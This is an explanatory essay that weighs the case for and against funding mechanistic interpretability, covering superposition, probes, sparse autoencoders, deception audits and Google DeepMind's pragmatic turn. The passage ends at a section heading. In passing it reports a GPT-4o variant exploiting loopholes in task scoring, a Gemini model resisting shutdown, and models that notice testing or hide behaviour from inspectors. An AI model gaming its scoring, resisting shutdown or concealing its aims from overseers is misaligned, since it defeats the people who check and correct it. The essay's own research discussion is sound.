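# The strongest arguments against investing in mechanistic interpretability, and the replies to them

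## What mechanistic interpretability is and what investing in it means

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and activity. Developers choose a network's general structure and a training procedure, and the procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network does its task well. Nobody designs what those numbers end up computing, so nobody knows in advance how the finished system arrives at an answer. Researchers in this field try to work it out after training.

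Mechanistic interpretability began with image-recognition networks in the 2010s and moved to language models, the systems behind chatbots, around 2021. Much of its support comes from people who hope it will make advanced AI safer. Its critics, some of whom work in AI safety, think it receives more money and talent than its results justify. They object that it is too narrow, has not helped with practical tasks, is too slow, is tied to one architecture and starts from the wrong level of detail.

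The field's own standard for success is fairly demanding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. An elegant explanation would not meet this standard if it didn't help anyone predict or change anything.

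### Activations, features and superposition

A network's parameters are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, stressed in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that researchers can see every one of these numbers. However, they don't know what the numbers mean.

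A neuron is a computing unit whose output is one activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention layers move information between words and feed-forward layers process each word's position separately. "Neuron" usually refers to a unit in the feed-forward layers. Some neurons have an obvious function. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "car detector" in an image network that responds to wheel detectors firing below the body of the car. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task, such as detecting a car. Anthropic has also traced circuits in language models. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

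Most neurons in language models are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A feature is a pattern of activation that represents something, such as a topic or a property of the text.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, so that its activations are a pair of numbers, and the network has to keep track of three features: whether a text is in French, whether it is about cooking and whether it contains computer code. There are too few neurons to go round. The network can still give each feature its own direction, with the three directions spaced evenly around a circle:

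- French = (1, 0)
- cooking = (−0.5, 0.87)
- code = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. It reads one back by taking the dot product of the stored pair and that feature's direction, which means multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. For a text with only the French feature, the stored pair is (1, 0) and the readout for French is correctly 1, but the readouts for cooking and code are −0.5 instead of 0. These errors are called interference, and they arise because three directions cannot all be at right angles to one another in two dimensions. Setting negative readouts to zero, a standard operation in neural networks, removes the interference in this example but not when features occur together.

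| Features present | Stored pair | Readouts (French, cooking, code) | With negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and cooking | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A French recipe registers at half strength for both French and cooking, and a French recipe with code in it looks identical to a text with none of the three features. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at a time. That is a reasonable assumption for language, since any one passage touches on very few of the possible topics, and a real network has thousands of dimensions in which to spread the directions out. But superposition makes individual neurons harder to interpret. The first neuron in the example outputs −0.5 for both cooking and code, so nobody could tell a recipe from a program by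 looking at that neuron alone.

Researchers again disagree about how severe superposition is in real networks. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, argued in a blog post that researchers had been misinterpreting it. One neuron in an early image network had seemed to respond arbitrarily to both cars and cats, but Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that the two share. In the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

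In November, Goodfire followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which reported switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is good evidence that single neurons are easier to describe than many had assumed, at least in one model, though the team grants that some are truly polysemantic. It does not refute Hilton, because a person could have a fair description of every neuron and still not know how billions of interactions between them produce a decision.

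### Four basic tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property. To build one for deception, they might collect transcripts that people have labelled honest or deceptive, record the model's activations on each, and fit a weight to every activation. The probe then multiplies activations by weights and converts the sum into a probability. Probes take little compute to train and run, but they pick up anything that correlates with the label. Chris Olah, who led one of the first systematic research programmes in the field, gives an example in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). In the layer just before an image network forms a dog-head detector, it has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on that layer will detect dog heads very accurately, although the network has not yet combined the parts.

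Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one. If a is the activation pattern and v is the direction for a feature, researchers replace a with a + cv while the model is running, where c sets the strength of the change. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations, which shows that steering can be imprecise. Unlike a probe, steering can test whether a direction causes a behaviour. If adding the supposed "French" direction never makes the model write French, the label is probably wrong.

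Patching tests more precisely which parts of a model cause its output, by swapping activations between two runs of the same model. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of finding where a model stores the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball. Researchers ask the model which sport Jordan played and save the activations. They then ask the same question about Babe Ruth, but overwrite one part of the network with the saved values from the Jordan run. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carries the relevant information. If nothing changes, they try another part. Even a clean causal result can mislead. Nanda cites a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, because the model went on to give train directions to Rome. Later work found that a prompt which mentioned the tower and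 then asked for Barack Obama's birthplace could also get the answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a much stronger new fact that overrode the old one without replacing it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. It is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing the features beforehand. Call the original activations x. The SAE turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, none of them below zero. It multiplies each strength by that feature's direction in the dictionary and adds everything up to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training makes the following loss as small as possible over a great many activations:

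L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rewritten ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths times a constant λ that the researchers choose. A small λ gives accurate reconstructions from a crowd of features that may be hard to interpret; a large one gives a handful of features and loses information. (Designers usually fix the length of the dictionary directions as well. Otherwise the SAE could dodge the penalty by shrinking the strengths and stretching the directions.)

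The two-neuron example shows why the penalty helps. If the dictionary contains only directions along the neurons' axes, reconstructing the cooking pattern (−0.5, 0.87) takes two entries, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, and the penalty is 1.37λ. If the dictionary contains the cooking direction itself, reconstructing the pattern takes one entry with strength 1, and the penalty is λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty pushes training towards the second dictionary. But the loss doesn't measure whether the network uses a feature or whether the feature means anything to a person, so researchers have to check both separately, often by steering or patching.

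Anthropic used SAEs to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. They include one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

### What the field was meant to deliver

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out a programme of mechanistic interpretability for transformers, which they compared to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. They hoped to explain current safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate those of models that did not yet exist (quoted at length in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

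Supporters most often cite detecting deception as a use. Black-box methods, which test only a model's inputs and outputs, are weak against a model that behaves well in order to pass the tests. Amodei likens them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking. White-box methods also use the model's internals, where signs of deception might show up even if the answers look fine. The same argument applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which may omit what drove the decision.

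Amodei's larger aim is an audit, a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of catching a wide range of faults before release. Anthropic has tried a small version in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams had to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. Sharkey and colleagues add the goal of predicting how a model will act in situations nobody has tested and when a model in training might acquire a particular ability.

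The most ambitious hope was to guarantee how a model will behave. Olah wanted to be able to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every possible input, whereas ordinary testing measures average performance on a sample, and other inputs may be unlike anything in it. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to check a finite set of features instead of endless inputs. Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative when he proposed it, and Nanda has since given up on it. Nanda told Wiblin that no field of safety should be expected to provide that kind of confidence, and that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would already be very useful.

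### Who is investing, and how much

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described mechanistic interpretability as a small but fast-growing field. In July 2025 Nanda estimated that it had "a couple of hundred people", up from a handful five years earlier. Technical AI safety as a whole had very roughly 600 full-time researchers in 2025. If both estimates are about right, about a third of those researchers work on interpretability. But the two counts may not cover the same people, since many academics who study model internals would not say they work on safety.

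Anthropic made the field central to its research from the start, and in 2025 Amodei set a goal for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have teams. Charitable money and training programmes support work outside the big laboratories. The review by Sharkey and colleagues was put together for the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences by Apollo Research, which was a safety nonprofit when work on it began. The Anthropic Fellows Program funds newer researchers. One of its projects, described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation.

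The largest publicly known investments have gone to Goodfire. Within a year of its founding, the company raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That summer, OpenAI's staff struggled to work out how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked with Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November. That month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI also named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the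 four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company.

These figures are a weaker measure of safety spending than they might seem. A company's valuation is different from its research budget. Goodfire's investors expect a return from product sales, so few of them would have given the same money to another safety project.

Computing power makes up a smaller share of the cost of mechanistic interpretability than of training new models. Amodei points out that outsiders can study much of the subject without huge computing resources. Work on large models costs more. To test their neuron descriptions, for example, Tigges and colleagues compared the text they wrote against an entire corpus of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In most of the field, though, skilled people are probably scarcer than computing power.

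### Total value, marginal value and kinds of work

Disputes about investing in mechanistic interpretability tend to mix up three questions: whether the field has any value, whether the next researcher or dollar should go to it, and which kind of work within it deserves support.

A field's total value is the value of all its work, and its marginal value is what one more researcher or dollar would add. A field can have a high total value and a low marginal value. Suppose two hundred people in interpretability produce results worth 100 units, and one more person would add 0.1. Suppose also that twenty people on a neglected safety problem produce results worth 15 units, and one more would add 0.5. Interpretability is worth far more in total, but the next recruit should go to the neglected problem. A critic can therefore accept that interpretability has achieved something and still argue that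 the next grant would do more good elsewhere.

According to the summary of his interview with Wiblin, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research but still needs more people. Both can be true if alignment research as a whole is short of staff. It then matters a great deal where new recruits come from, because someone who would otherwise be improving advertising software is a gain for safety, while someone who leaves another safety team may not be. Donors face a similar question, since a grant achieves very little if it funds work that Goodfire's investors would have paid for anyway.

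Investing in interpretability can mean funding different kinds of work. Ambitious interpretability aims to understand fully how a network computes. Pragmatic interpretability means choosing problems for their usefulness to safety, using whatever method works, and testing progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. Representation engineering reads and changes high-level concepts in whole patterns of activation, without tracing circuits. Both of the best-known laboratory teams have moved away from the ambitious kind. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic's team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

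The distinction changes what a given experiment is evidence for. Researchers often test a method on a practical job, such as detecting harmful requests (a downstream task), and compare it with the simplest reasonable method for that job (a baseline). If an SAE does worse than a probe, that is evidence against SAEs but little evidence against studying activations, because the probe reads them too.

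## The case for moving money and researchers elsewhere

Two essays make most of the general case for spending less on interpretability. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) rejected most of the 20 ways Neel Nanda had listed in which the field might make AI safer. Segerie teaches AI safety and regrets having steered so many students into interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that more than a decade of work had brought almost no returns and that safety plans should assume it will not succeed. All three want less interpretability research but don't want it to stop, so they mostly dispute its marginal value.

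### Compression and the rare case

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can turn the terabytes of parameters in an advanced model into an explanation of less than a kilobyte. That is about a paragraph, roughly what a person can keep in mind at once. If someone could write one, they add, the model probably never needed to be so large. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who pointed out in 2018 that if people could use simple rules to tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. A summary can keep a model's main patterns, but it loses the many rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those are often the dangerous ones.

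Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved a version of this argument, showing that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong on at least one input. Rao treats the model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and the explanation as another function g that approximates f. The complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. If g gave the same output as f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(g) could not be less than K(f).

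The theorem is less damaging than it sounds, because it applies even if the explanation is only one bit simpler than the model and wrong about only one input, which no user will ever enter. It also concerns the shortest possible program equivalent to the model, which may be far smaller than the file of parameters.

Rao also uses a counting argument, which has more force. At most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a complexity of k bits or less. There are 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs, so there are 2^1024 rules that answer yes or no to each input, but fewer than 2^101 of those rules have a program of 100 bits or less. Almost all the rules therefore have no short description. But a trained network is not a rule picked at random, because it learned from data full of regularities, which make a shorter description possible.

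The requirement that an explanation fit into a paragraph is also doubtful. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, estimated in a comment on Segerie's essay that a full explanation of a model might be only 1,000 times shorter than the model itself. For a model with a trillion parameters, that comes to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. People could query it without reading it all, as lawyers do with statutes. Greenblatt thinks the field is very far from producing such an explanation.

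Many safety questions can be answered without understanding the whole network. Rao shows that an explanation can be far simpler if it has to be accurate only for a limited range of inputs. To learn why a model answered "Austin", a researcher needs the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin and can ignore the rest of the network. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. A researcher can run one input through a network a thousand times and change a different activation each time. Segerie grants that this makes interpretability more feasible than neuroscience.

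However, an explanation of one answer helps only once somebody has the right input. A team could trace ten thousand ordinary answers and still not know which strange prompt makes the model dangerous. Compression is therefore a strong objection to the hope of guarantees that cover every input, though a weak one to using interpretability to investigate a behaviour that somebody has already noticed.

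### Can a list of features certify a model?

Olah's idea for getting such a guarantee was to check a finite list of features instead of endless inputs, which researchers call enumerative safety. Segerie considers it doomed, mainly because a feature is not dangerous in itself. If channel 127 in layer 53 of an image network seems to represent a gun, the network might be dangerous, or it might just be good at spotting guns. Similarly, you can't reliably judge whether a substance is poisonous from a list of its atoms.

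The abilities that worry safety researchers, such as hacking or flattering users, draw on many ordinary parts of a model. Segerie's best example is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. This probably depends on features for the date, the location and what the user needs. None of these features would alarm an inspector, and removing them would make the product worse.

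Some dangers also depend on things outside the network. Suppose a model looks up a recipe and does whatever it says. A perfect account of the model's internals would describe how it looks up and follows recipes, but whether the result is harmful depends on the recipe. This is a practical problem for any model that reads web pages and acts on them.

Segerie also objected in 2023 that nobody had a workable list of things to inspect. Superposition rules out going through the neurons one at a time, and there are too many possible directions to check. SAEs have since weakened this objection by providing long but finite lists. One person working nonstop would need 57 years to inspect Anthropic's 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet at a minute each, and AI systems could share the work. Combinations of features are still a problem, because 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs and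 more than 10^21 triples, too many for anyone to inspect in advance.

A monitor could instead look only at the combinations that occur while the model is running, since few features are active at a time. Dmitry Vaintrob develops a hopeful version of this idea in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*. Engineers can work out whether a bridge is stable from its rods and joints, without tracking the crystals in the steel, because small-scale details affect the large-scale behaviour only in a few well-understood ways. If networks separate into levels in a similar way, deception would be one of the high-level behaviours, and perhaps only a couple of those are active for any one token. Checking every token for deception could then take very little compute. Nobody has shown that networks work like this, and Vaintrob calls it a plausible story rather than a prediction.

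There is better evidence that single features can at least serve as warnings. A reader who returned to Segerie's essay in 2025 pointed to an OpenAI experiment on two versions of GPT-4o, one of which had learned to exploit loopholes in how its tasks were scored. Both versions showed 0% misaligned behaviour on OpenAI's main test, but a feature that researchers had labelled "toxic persona" was noticeably more active in the version that exploited loopholes. This difference, which the main test did not detect, counts against any blanket claim that features are uninformative about danger. It does not support using features to certify that a model is safe, because an inactive "toxic persona" feature would not have shown that.

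Segerie later reviewed the essay and accepted that some of its claims were now incorrect. SAEs and representation engineering had made the field look more promising, though big problems remained. Segerie's priorities for the safety community did not change.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Neel Nanda argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability might well show that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, but that failing to find misalignment is little evidence that the model is safe. Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

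Some invented numbers show the asymmetry. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive. An interpretability test catches 60% of deceptive models and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is deceptive jumps from 10% to 87%. If the test finds nothing, and m is the share of deceptive models that it misses, the chance becomes

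P(deceptive | nothing found) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9 × 0.99)

With m = 0.4, this is about 4%. The developer has learned something, but not enough to trust the model with anything important. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To reduce the chance of deception to 0.1% in this example, the test would have to catch more than 99% of deceptive models. Nobody could be sure that it did, because researchers can measure the miss rate only on models they already know to be deceptive, and a future model may hide its aims differently.

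Nanda gives several reasons to expect interpretability tools to miss things. SAEs and similar tools reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the errors might contain the information that matters. Researchers have no ground truth about what a network is computing, so they judge their progress by rough proxies. Networks also seem to contain some clean structure along with many special cases and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the clean part but isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways the tools can't decode.

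There may not even be a deceptive thought to find. Segerie borrows an example from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, because it has never needed one. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still do it when the chance came. Even a perfect reading of the model's present thoughts would miss that risk.

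A reader of Nanda's post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest, where any deception would have to be. Nanda worried about what might emerge from many pieces that each make sense alone. The main doubt, though, was whether anyone could reach 99.9%. Another reader replied that they knew of no explanation that accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain.

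Other critics argue that reliable detection is impossible in principle. Cryptography shows that a program can hide a behaviour so well that no feasible inspection will reveal it, and a neural network is flexible enough to contain such a program. Vaintrob accepts that a deceptive model no larger than GPT-3 could, in theory, defeat any inspector that fits into our universe. But the proof shows only that such networks could exist. Training produces networks that an algorithm can reach by many small adjustments, and there is no particular reason to expect those to contain well-made ciphers. Similarly, no method can settle such questions for every possible piece of ordinary software, but engineers do formally verify some of the programs that people use.

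This reply refutes the claim of impossibility but little else. Vaintrob considers a blanket argument refuted if it fails in one reasonably plausible future, and rates none of the futures described as more than 50% likely. Vaintrob also doesn't claim that interpretability matters more than political coordination or black-box testing. A donor who accepts every step of the reply has a reason to fund some basic research, but no guidance from it on how much.

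Nanda still wants to fund the field because the alternatives also have deep flaws. Models can already tell when someone is testing them, which undermines black-box methods. In the July interview, *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he warned against massively scaling down investment because there is no guarantee. Hubinger, replying to Segerie, thought the ways of preventing deception without interpretability, including reading a model's chain of thought, looked even harder.

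If every method is unreliable, researchers should combine methods that fail in different ways. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their misses are independent, together they miss 4%. If they always miss the same models, the second test adds nothing. Nanda expects interpretability to be useful mainly as a partly independent check of this kind. Probes need little enough compute to run all the time, and researchers can run a slower test when a probe fires. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become a "big convert" to probes, a boring technique that works. Steering might make a model respond to a test as it would to real use, so that the test gives a truer picture of its behaviour. And when a model does something odd, such as putting a security flaw into important code, researchers can use interpretability to find possible causes and then check them by other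 means.

This defence is modest. Nanda would probably not make interpretability the top priority for the first very powerful systems, and names chain-of-thought monitoring as an easier win. One can accept all of this and still think that too many people work in the field.

### Do attention and money follow results?

Hendrycks and Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability gets too much attention, and that the attention depends more on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers" than on the field's record. They describe a series of techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values, so the maps could not have been showing what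 the network had learned. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences.

Both failures are real, but the BERT result counts more against mechanistic interpretability. Saliency maps highlight parts of the input and do not trace the network's internal parts, so they belong to an older and broader kind of research. The BERT result shows how easily people can find meaning in a handful of striking examples.

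Segerie's evidence is what newcomers choose to work on. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. An ARENA organiser objected that the projects exist to teach engineering and teamwork, and that students had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers. This makes the ARENA figure weaker evidence of where careers end up, but it also somewhat supports the complaint that people choose the topic because of who is around them.

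Several defenders concede part of this argument. The AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with Segerie's essay but thought, given those numbers, that people were probably overemphasizing interpretability in junior projects. In a comment on Nanda's post, a researcher in AI control, which tries to keep AI systems safe even if they are working against their overseers, complained of years of "unreasonable levels of emphasis" on interpretability.

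The charge against grantmakers is harder to establish. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large charitable funder, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. At least five concern models' internals, including activation monitoring and benchmarks for interpretability. Other areas include the "psychology" of models studied from outside and whether models can hide dangerous behaviour from evaluators. So interpretability had a large place on the list but did not exclude other work. However, the list doesn't show how much money went to each area.

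Commercial demand may be a better reason for donors to hold back. Amodei points out that companies avoid using AI in high-stakes finance and other safety-critical work partly because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour. If better interpretability would open those markets, AI developers have a reason to fund it themselves, and much less reason to fund, say, work on rules that would slow them down.

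What would the critics fund instead? They do not agree. Hendrycks and Hiscott would keep studying models' internals, but through representation engineering. Hendrycks helped to develop that approach, so their preference is not a neutral one. Segerie would move further away, towards:

- technical work for AI governance, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and practical standards for auditing and licensing
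- public demonstrations of what AI could do in the wrong hands, and other outreach
- adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and training against them
- ways to keep models reasoning in plain English, so that people can read their chain of thought

Segerie's list reflects the view that even complete success at interpretability would leave most of the danger in place. People understand exactly how nuclear weapons work, and the weapons are still dangerous. Many AI disasters would not involve a deceptive model. And if a careful developer held back a model it had found to be dangerous, a competitor could still release a similar one. Segerie therefore thinks that coordination between developers and governments is worth far more than any tool for reading activations.

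This case is weakest on the value of the alternatives. Ngo objected that Segerie had listed alternatives without arguing that they were valuable, and Segerie agreed that the positive case for governance work still had to be written. Some of the alternatives may also not work. Segerie put a 60% chance on models continuing to do their important reasoning in readable text, while Fabien Roger, the AI control researcher who proposed the idea, gave it 20%. Roger thought future models might well reason in a form that people cannot read.

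An argument from opportunity cost needs an estimate of what the next researcher would achieve in interpretability and elsewhere, and neither side has one. The critics do have good evidence that interpretability attracts people for reasons other than its safety record. This makes it more likely that the next recruit would do more good elsewhere, but it doesn't show where. Potts, an interpretability researcher, is enthusiastic about the field but comes close to the critics on how to spend money now. If Potts's livelihood depended on judging the risk of a particular model, Potts would pay for massive adversarial testing of its behaviour and rely on that in the near term. Potts would also make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually start to fail.

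### Could the research do harm?

Segerie also worries that insight into how networks compute will help developers build more capable ones. Capabilities are much easier to measure than safety, so developers may use a discovery to improve capabilities first. The standard example is the induction head, an attention component that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and copies what came next. Studying induction heads helped researchers design better network architectures. The logit lens, an interpretability tool, reads a model's provisional answer at an intermediate layer. Researchers had used a very similar method to make models run faster, but nobody had turned it into a system for monitoring models for deception.

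Defenders don't dispute the facts. Potts also cites induction heads, but as a success, because they led to better state-space models, which are an alternative to the transformer. Potts's other example is from 2013, when two researchers used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to find a better design for it. Potts wants the field to produce more improvements like these and sees them as a reason to invest, though anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast should count them as a harm.

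The examples are also hard to reconcile with the claim that returns have been "roughly nonexistent", unless the critic says that the returns went to capabilities and not to safety. If Hendrycks and Hiscott's compression argument is right, and a short, complete explanation of a model would let people build a far more efficient one, then the most ambitious interpretability research would be the most useful to developers racing ahead. Research aimed at partial explanations would carry less of this risk.

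A passage that Segerie quotes in support attributes most modern AI progress to scale and tinkering with architectures. It counts only two papers, both from one laboratory, in which interpretability had improved language models. The passage adds that this could change as models become more expensive, because trial and error will cost more and researchers may look to interpretability for ideas. Segerie also cites a proposal by Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, that interpretability researchers keep any insight that could significantly advance capabilities to themselves. Secrecy would limit the harm but also keep the insight from other safety teams.

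Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the objection proves too much. Any technique for building AI that does what people want could also make AI more useful, so the argument would count against most alignment research. Segerie largely accepted this, having come to think that most alignment work matters less than governance. For anyone who agrees with him, the risk of advancing capabilities is a reason to move money out of interpretability. But if the choice is between interpretability and another technical project, the risk matters only if it is greater for interpretability, and two papers are weak evidence that it is.

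False confidence may be the more immediate harm. Segerie recalls spending five hours on the mechanics of induction heads and coming away with a mostly illusory feeling of understanding. A developer could make the same mistake with much higher stakes by treating an audit that found nothing as permission to release a model. In a comment on Nanda's post, a researcher with experience in neuroscience called this a big failure mode and suggested serious work on what interpretability methods fail to catch. That work would need interpretability researchers, so making cuts throughout the field could worsen the problem.

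## The two main defences of the field

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability disagree about what to fund. Those who take the pragmatic position accept much of the critics' case against full understanding, but think people who can work with a model's internals should use that skill on current safety problems. Those who take the ambitious position think full understanding is still the best reason to invest in the field. The main statements of the two positions came out four days apart in December 2025.

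### How Google DeepMind's team chooses its work

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for near-complete reverse engineering of neural networks, hoping this would eventually make AI safer. Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why the team had dropped that aim. The team now looks for problems that matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI) going well and that it is better placed than other researchers to solve. AGI here means AI that can match people at most mental work.

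Nanda and colleagues changed their methods partly because they had found it easy to fool themselves. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged each new design by how accurate its reconstructions were. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team learned far more when it tried SAEs on practical tasks, with mostly poor results. They think they would have progressed much faster if they had done this from the start.

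A focused project now begins with a theory of change, an account of how the work could make AI safer. The researchers use it to pick a "North Star", a goal that would be a meaningful step towards safety. A North Star usually concerns future models, so they also need a proxy task they can attempt on current models. If success on that task wouldn't make them believe they were closer to the North Star, they look for another.

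Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang followed this pattern in a project that the team supervised. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If every example contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as a hint that the model is in training, the model may learn to depend on the cue. Their North Star was to control what a model learns in such cases. For the proxy task, they fine-tuned a model on data that always contained a misleading cue and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several ideas failed, including removing the unwanted concept from the training updates. Removing the concept's directions from the model's activations during training worked. The method could even prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much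 more widely. It required finding the relevant directions but not tracing the circuits that used them.

Researchers should attempt a proxy task with the simplest methods first, a rule the team calls method minimalism. They might change the prompt, read the chain of thought, train a probe or steer the model. They might also force the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and see how it continues. They should try something more elaborate or invent a new method only if these fail. Simple methods give more insight for the time spent. Each added complication brings more settings to adjust and more places for bugs, and developers are unlikely to run a very complicated tool on a leading model. When a Gemini model resisted being shut down, for example, the team explained the behaviour by reading the chain of thought and rewording the prompt, without examining the model's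 internals.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity in exploratory projects, but only for a fixed period. They start by choosing a setting that resembles future systems in important ways. The team aims for two weeks and tells people to stop every few days to ask what the big idea is. At the end, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they may extend the period once, and then they should move on. The task has to test the model's behaviour, because researchers can too easily convince themselves that a feature looks meaningful.

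Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin began one such project by comparing a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought, with the base model it was trained from. The two made similar predictions almost everywhere. They differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider a step. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued the reasoning fairly well. This suggested that the base model could already backtrack and that training had mostly taught it when to do so. The researchers used a proxy task last, to test this claim about how the model works. They had the base model write the answer, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and steered the base model to backtrack at those points. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

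Much of this is not mechanistic interpretability, as Nanda and colleagues readily say. They divide research by the methods it uses and by what it is for:

| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | Monitoring a model with probes, or steering it |
| Black-box methods | Reading the chain of thought, or supplying the start of an answer | Most ordinary machine learning |

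The team once worked only in the top left cell and now works in every cell except the bottom right. So a donor who funds this kind of "interpretability" may be paying for work that doesn't involve looking inside a model.

### What the pragmatists concede

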